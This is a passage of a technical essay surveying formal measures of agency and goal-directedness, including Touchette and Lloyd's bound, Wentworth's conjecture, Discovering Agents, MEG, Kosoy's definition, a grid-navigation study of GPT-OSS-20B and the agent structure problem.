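The later paper specifies that the "largest open-loop reduction" is the largest over every possible starting distribution, not just the actual one. Suppose a trolley is equally likely to be in any of 1,024 bays, so its entropy is 10 bits. One program brings it to bay 1 from any bay in the left half of the hall but sends it to a random bay from the right half. Another program does the reverse. A controller with no information about the trolley's position removes about 4 bits of entropy with either program. A controller with one bit of information, which half the trolley is in, can pick the right program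 and remove all 10, about 6 bits more.

The theorem still holds because its open-loop term covers the case where the trolley is certain to start in the left half, where the first program removes 9 bits by itself. The inequality would be false if that term used the actual starting distribution.

*Proof Explained*, an online guide to the theorem, presents it as a selection theorem: if a policy reduces entropy by more than any blind policy could, it must have information about its environment. This inference needs only the observed reduction and the limit for blind policies and, like the good regulator theorem, doesn't need a goal. *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021) notes that Delvenne and Sandberg later extended the analysis from entropy to general convex cost functions. Unlike entropy, a cost function can favor one state over others, so it can supply a goal as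 an input.

### How much can one bit of observation unlock?

John Wentworth asked a similar question using a measure that does involve goals. We give a system a randomly chosen goal, let it act, and count how many bits about the goal an observer could recover from the outcome. The score is the highest count that any way of responding to goals could achieve. A lift that goes to whichever of eight floors someone requests scores 3 bits, while one that always goes to the ground floor scores 0, even though its destination is certain.

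Wentworth conjectured that observing n extra bits can raise the score by at most n bits. The switch fits the conjecture. A controller that can't see the switch has no influence on its final position, while one that can see it can set it to either position on request, which scores 1 bit.

But the conjecture is false. One counterexample is a machine that prints any million-bit message if the sender also enters a random 50-bit password, and otherwise prints zeros. A sender who doesn't know the password guesses it about once in 10¹⁵ attempts, so the score is about a billionth of a bit, while a sender who sees the password scores a million bits. The gain can be "arbitrarily many" bits, as dr s (2023) writes in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization*.

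Observing a single bit can raise the score by hundreds of bits. Suppose the machine accepts a 1,001-bit number but first tosses a hidden coin, then prints the number only if it is even after heads or odd after tails. A sender who can't see the coin loses half the messages and scores about 500 bits, while one who can see it always sends a number that will be printed and scores about 1,000. Wentworth came to expect that one observed bit can do little more than double the score. The bound can't be exactly double, because in the switch example the score rises from 0 to 1.

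The password machine is consistent with Touchette and Lloyd's bound. Their open-loop term covers every starting distribution, including one in which the password is always the same. A sender with that password built in wouldn't need to look at it, so under their bound, most of what the password unlocks counts as achievable without observation. Wentworth's comparison, by contrast, holds the distribution of passwords fixed.

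Wentworth's measure is closer to a notion of optimization than the distances are, because the outcome has to vary with the goal. But the lift scores well without searching or planning, and so does a telephone line if the caller's message counts as the goal. The score measures how much someone can control the outcome through the system, and it would be the same even if nobody ever gave the system a goal.

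## Which results cannot be stated without a definition of an agent or a goal?

Most of the results so far still hold if we replace the agent with a mechanism that has no goal. A few others are about agency itself, so stating their conclusions requires a definition of it. These results concern which parts of a system are agents, how goal-directed a policy is, and whether a system that acts like an agent is also built like one.

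### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy if its actions had different effects. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit is an agent, because it would change the price if it learned that customers had become more sensitive to price.

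Under this definition, the warehouse robot that compares scores is an agent and the one on the rail is not, although they have the same policy. Suppose the door starts jamming on 80 per cent of nights, and someone gives both robots the new figure. Trying for shelf A is now worth 1 point on average, and the dock is still worth 2. The robot that compares scores goes to the dock, while the one on the rail enters the corridor as before.

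Kenton and colleagues make this precise with a causal graph, in which arrows run from each variable to those it directly affects. The robot's choice affects where it ends up, which affects the score. Each variable also has a *mechanism variable*, which specifies how the variable depends on its causes. The robot's policy is the mechanism for its choice, the chance of a jam is part of the mechanism for where it ends up, and the list of scores is the mechanism for the score.

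An experimenter then does the following:

1. Change one variable at a time while holding all but one of the others fixed, and draw an arrow if the remaining one responds.
2. Mark an arrow from one mechanism to another as *terminal* if it passes two checks. The response must persist when the variable at the arrow's start no longer affects anything else, and it must stop when the variable at the arrow's end no longer affects anything.
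3. Label a variable a decision if a terminal arrow leads into its mechanism, and a utility if one leads out. Decisions and utilities connected by terminal arrows belong to the same agent.

If the dock's score rises to 6, the robot that compares scores switches to the dock. It would have no reason to respond to the scores if its choice no longer affected where it ended up. The arrow from the scores to the policy is therefore terminal, but the arrow from the chance of a jam is not, because the robot would ignore that chance if every place had the same score. The procedure identifies the robot as the decision-maker, the score as its utility and its location as only a means. It identifies no agent in the rail case, because nothing changes the policy there.

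A thermostat, like the rail, is not an agent, because it doesn't adapt if someone replaces the heater with a cooler. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat together with its design process is an agent. Similarly, Kenton and colleagues count the training process in reinforcement learning as an agent, but generally not the finished policy, which no longer adapts.

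Their main theorem is that the procedure recovers the correct decisions, utilities and owners under these assumptions:

- every agent knows about each change to the mechanisms and responds by maximizing expected utility;
- agents break ties in a fixed order;
- terminal arrows lead only into the mechanisms of decisions;
- the experimenter can make any variable depend on its causes in any deterministic way;
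- causal paths connect each agent's decisions to its own utilities, and separate agents don't share these connections.

To detect a decision, the experimenter picks a path from the decision to a utility and makes each later variable on it copy the one before. The utility then equals the agent's choice of 0 or 1, so the agent picks 1. When the experimenter reverses the last step, the agent switches to 0, which reveals an arrow. If the decision has no effects, all options tie and the fixed order prevents a switch, so the arrow is terminal. The third assumption rules out false positives.

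The theorem starts with agents that maximize expected utility and shows that the procedure finds them. It doesn't show that everything that adapts has a utility function. The proof needs only that the policy responds when, and only when, its consequences for the score change, which is a weaker condition than maximization. In the warehouse, a robot that always took the option with the lowest expected score would produce the same graph, as would one that took the best option 80 per cent of the time and the runner-up otherwise.

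Without the last assumption, the procedure wrongly merges a human and a robot that share a utility into one agent, and it can miss an agent that influences its own utility only through another agent's response. The labels also depend on which variables the analyst includes. If the graph leaves out the score, the procedure labels the robot's location as its utility. An actor-critic system, in which one component picks actions and another predicts their reward, contains two agents in a detailed graph and one in a coarser graph.

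### How well a goal predicts behaviour

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), MacDermott, Fox and colleagues object that the same causal model can be drawn with or without mechanism variables, and that the procedure finds an agent only when those variables are included. Following Dennett's intentional stance, they instead propose that a policy is goal-directed to the extent that a utility function helps predict it.

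To measure this, they take a utility function *U* and every expected utility that some policy can achieve. For each of these levels, they find the policy that achieves it while otherwise being as random as possible. These policies represent all degrees of competence at pursuing *U*, with no other pattern in their behaviour. The *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) of a policy π is

MEG*_U*(π) = max over π′ of E_π[Σ (log π′(*d* | *s*) − log(1/*m*))],

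where π′ ranges over those policies, the sum runs over π's decisions, *d* is the option taken, *s* is what the system knows at the time and *m* is the number of options. MEG is therefore how much better the best π′ predicts the decisions than a uniform guess does.

In the paper's example, a mouse sees cheese to its left or right, with equal probability, and then moves left or right. Suppose it moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. The best π′ also does so 80 per cent of the time, and its average log probability is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. A uniform guess scores log ½ = −0.69. The difference, 0.19 nats, is the mouse's MEG.

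The table adds other mice and a second possible target, the side on which the mouse ends up.

| Mouse's policy | MEG towards cheese | MEG towards a side |
|---|---|---|
| Always towards the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time | 0.19 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0 | 0 |
| Always away from the cheese | 0.69 | 0 |
| Always right | 0 | 0.69 |

MacDermott and colleagues prove three basic properties:

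- Rescaling a utility function or adding a constant to it makes no difference.
- MEG is never negative, and it is zero for a uniformly random policy. It reaches its maximum, the sum of log *m* over all decisions, if the policy is the only optimal one or the only worst one.
- MEG is zero if the decisions can't affect the utility.

A mouse that avoids cheese scores as high for goal-directedness as one that seeks it, because neither pattern is likely to be an accident. MacDermott and colleagues mention that a minus sign could mark the difference. Success at an easy goal is weaker evidence of goal-directedness, since many more policies do well at it. In a small simulated grid, an optimal policy scored 37.8 when the goal was a single square and 16.8 when it covered three.

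When the utility function is unknown, the measure is the highest score across all utility functions over a chosen set of target variables. If those variables include the system's own actions, every deterministic policy can get the maximum score, for the same reason that Shah's construction works. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by choosing target variables that exclude the actions.

Another theorem concerns intermediate goals. Suppose that once we know the variables *S*, a system's decisions tell us nothing more about a target *T*. Then the system is at least as goal-directed towards *S* as towards *T*. For example, if the robot's decisions today affect next week's stock only through the state of the warehouse tonight, the robot is at least as goal-directed towards tonight's state as towards next week's stock. The proof converts any utility function on *T* into one on *S* by giving each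 value of *S* the expected utility that follows from it. Every policy then has the same expected utility under both functions, so the same policies π′ are available to predict the system's decisions.

The condition explains why the cheese-seeking mouse scores 0 for sides. The mouse's movement also carries information about where the cheese was, so knowing where the mouse ends up isn't enough. If *S* also includes the cheese's location, the mouse scores 0.69 for *S* too.

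This theorem can't be stated without a measure of goal-directedness, but it depends on few of MEG's details. The same proof works for any measure that depends on the utility function only through the expected utility of each policy. The theorem would hold even for a crude measure that gives 1 to a policy that is uniquely optimal for some utility function on the chosen variables and 0 to all others.

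MEG also can't distinguish between the two warehouse robots, because it depends only on what a policy does in one environment. Two almost identical policies can have very different scores if an early difference sends them to different places. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that measuring MEG after changes to the environment might help, which would bring it closer to the approach in *Discovering Agents*.

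### Goals that are simpler than the behaviour

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, uses description length to exclude contrived goals. In her definition, a policy π has *goal-directed intelligence* of at least *g* if there are a utility function *U* and beliefs ζ about the environment such that every policy π′ that does at least as well by them satisfies

K(π′) ≥ K(*U*) + D(ζ) + *g*.

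Here K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces x. D(ζ) measures, in bits, how far the beliefs ζ depart from a universal prior that gives more weight to simple environments. Suppose K is 400 bits for the utility function, D(ζ) is 100 bits, and K is at least 2,000 bits for every policy that does as well. Then *g* is at least 2,000 − 400 − 100 = 1,500.

A random table scores almost nothing on *g* under Shah's utility function, because that function is about as long as the policy. Any policy π is one of the policies that do at least as well as itself, so its *g* can't exceed K(π), the length of the shortest program that computes it. A robot that always moves left therefore also scores low, since its program is short. A policy with infinite *g*, which Kosoy calls perfectly goal-directed, can't be computable, because every computable policy has a finite program.

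A robot that takes the shortest route to its dock also scores low, even if its moves would fill a long table, because a short program can compute them all from the dock's location. Kosoy therefore has another version that also counts computing time and memory. Finding the best route can take much more computation than checking whether the robot has arrived, so the policy can be more complex than its goal under this version.

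If the goal and beliefs are given in advance, *g* is essentially Yudkowsky's optimization power, with policies as the outcomes and shorter policies more probable by default. Changing the programming language changes *g* by at most a constant. Kosoy's other claims are mostly conjectures, including that chance is unlikely to produce a high score and that a policy with a high enough score has a nearly definite goal. She later thought her formal statement of the second conjecture was false.

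### Does it matter that the observer chooses the model?

*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* argues that measures like maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG) show how well a formal model fits a system, rather than detecting an objective property of it, and that several models may fit equally well.

Some of the paper's examples are weaker objections to MEG than they seem. In one, the grid contains no cheese, so no policy does better than wandering at random, and MEG is zero for all of them. In another, a black hole replaces the cheese and the mouse falls in whichever way it goes. The paper leaves open whether MEG is zero here too, but MacDermott and colleagues' proof needs only that all policies have the same expected utility, which is true in this case. Zero is a sensible score in both examples because the mouse's movements make no difference.

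The problem of how finely to describe a goal is harder. A mouse might want any cheese, or only one brand. If the grid contains only that brand, the two utility functions predict the same behaviour and get the same score. Adding another brand would separate them, but someone could always propose a finer distinction. The paper also considers two mice that react to each other's moves at the same time. This creates a loop in the causal graph, and the methods for handling such loops quickly require too much computation.

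The measures can still support theorems. Once the observer chooses the decision and target variables, the policy and environment determine the MEG score. The theorem about intermediate goals describes how that score can change when the observer switches from one target to another. But such theorems can't establish that a system is goal-directed regardless of which variables the observer chooses.

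A high goal-directedness score is evidence that a system pursues something related to the targets the auditor chose, but a low score may only mean that the auditor chose the wrong targets. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* accepts that these measures can be useful in practice if their users are open about assumptions such as the choice of targets.

### Measuring a language-model agent

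In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), Arghal, Chen and colleagues tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on grids from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. The model could see the whole grid and had to reach a goal square one step at a time. The researchers compared the model's moves with those of an optimal policy instead of computing MEG.

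The share of optimal moves fell as the grids got larger and had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its non-optimal moves were towards the key.

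A model may make a smaller share of optimal moves on a large grid because it is worse at finding the way, so the drop doesn't show that it is less goal-directed. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* describes a 2025 method by Everitt and colleagues that tries to separate ability from goal-directedness by estimating what a model can do, then comparing its behaviour with the best use of those abilities. Good behaviour is also ambiguous, because a system with other goals might behave well when that serves them.

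Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small classifiers that extract information from a model's internal activity. The probes recovered a rough map of the grid, with approximate positions for the model and the goal, and some of the model's planned moves. The model's actions were broadly consistent with this map. After the model reasoned in text, its internal activity contained less information about the layout and more about the next move.

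*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* reports a failure with a different kind of probe. Classifiers that read the weights of up to 1,000 small networks, each trained on one of two tasks, couldn't tell which task a network had learned. The paper concludes that goals aren't directly encoded. But many different sets of weights can do the same job, so failing to read a goal from raw weights is weak evidence that a network's activity contains no goal-related information. Conversely, finding where a model represents the goal square doesn't establish that reaching the square is the model's goal.

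### From behaviour to structure

The theorems about these definitions mostly show that the definitions work as intended. The procedure in *Discovering Agents* finds the agents that its assumptions describe, and MEG assigns sensible scores to random and optimal policies. The theorem about intermediate goals isn't obvious from the definition, but it still relates one MEG score to another. A theorem connecting two independent notions, such as how a system behaves and how it works inside, would be more informative.

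Dovetail's wiki page *Agent structure problem* calls the problem a "pre-formal conjecture" that a system with agent-like behaviour probably has agent-like structure. Scott Garrabrant wrote about the idea in 2019, and Wentworth's *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022) developed a version about systems that steer distant parts of the world. In Alex Altair's version, agent-like structure means having a world model, a planner that uses it to predict the results of actions, and a representation of values that ranks those results.

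Altair imagines running every policy in a large class of environments for *t* steps and keeping the policies that

- perform within δ of the ideal;
- have a program of at most *n* bits.

The hoped-for theorem is that each remaining policy has a degree of agent structure of at least 1 − ε, on a scale from 0 to 1. Here ε depends on *t*, δ and *n*, and shrinks towards zero as the runs get longer and the performance gets closer to ideal. Altair stresses that this isn't yet a conjecture, because most of the terms still lack definitions.

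The behavioural side needs a definition because some tasks can be solved without a model or a plan. If the only environments are mazes without loops, for example, a robot can always get out by following the left-hand wall. The limit on program length is meant to exclude lookup tables, which can imitate any policy for a limited time. With two possible observations at each step, a table that covers every sequence of up to 30 observations has more than two billion rows. But the limit must be loose enough to allow at least one real agent, or the theorem may not apply to anything.

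The structural side of the theorem needs a definition that refers to the program, not only to its inputs and outputs. If "agent structure" just meant near-ideal performance, the theorem would be trivial. The definition also has to cover planners that only approximate the textbook version, while giving lookup tables and wall-followers a low score. Nobody has such a measure, and even with one, the theorem would not cover an agent hidden inside a policy if that agent had no effect on performance during the test.

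The closest results concern the world model. As Nayebi points out, classical results show that an optimal system can work by tracking beliefs about its environment, but not that it must. Newer theorems, such as those of Cifuentes, show that good performance across suitable tasks does require certain information. *World Models in Pieces* (2026) shows why the performance condition matters. If a policy doesn't meet the performance bound in the real environment, we can construct a different environment in which it does. An observer who sees only the policy could mistake the constructed environment for the real one.

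None of these results provides a planner or values. The experimenter supplies the goals, and the machine that stores transition probabilities passes the tests without planning. A system that adapts *well* to every change in its environment must have a causal model. But Richens and colleagues warn that assuming such adaptation practically amounts to assuming the model, so using the definition in *Discovering Agents* to prove that a system has one risks circular reasoning.

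A proof would therefore have to start from performance and rule out every short program that lacks agent structure. Limiting program length doesn't rule out the wall-follower, which is shorter than a planner, but adding mazes with loops does, because the wall-follower can circle a detached wall forever. The proof would need to show that the environments contain a similar trap for every other shortcut, including ones nobody has thought of. A shortcut without a trap would disprove the conjecture, a result Altair would find equally exciting.
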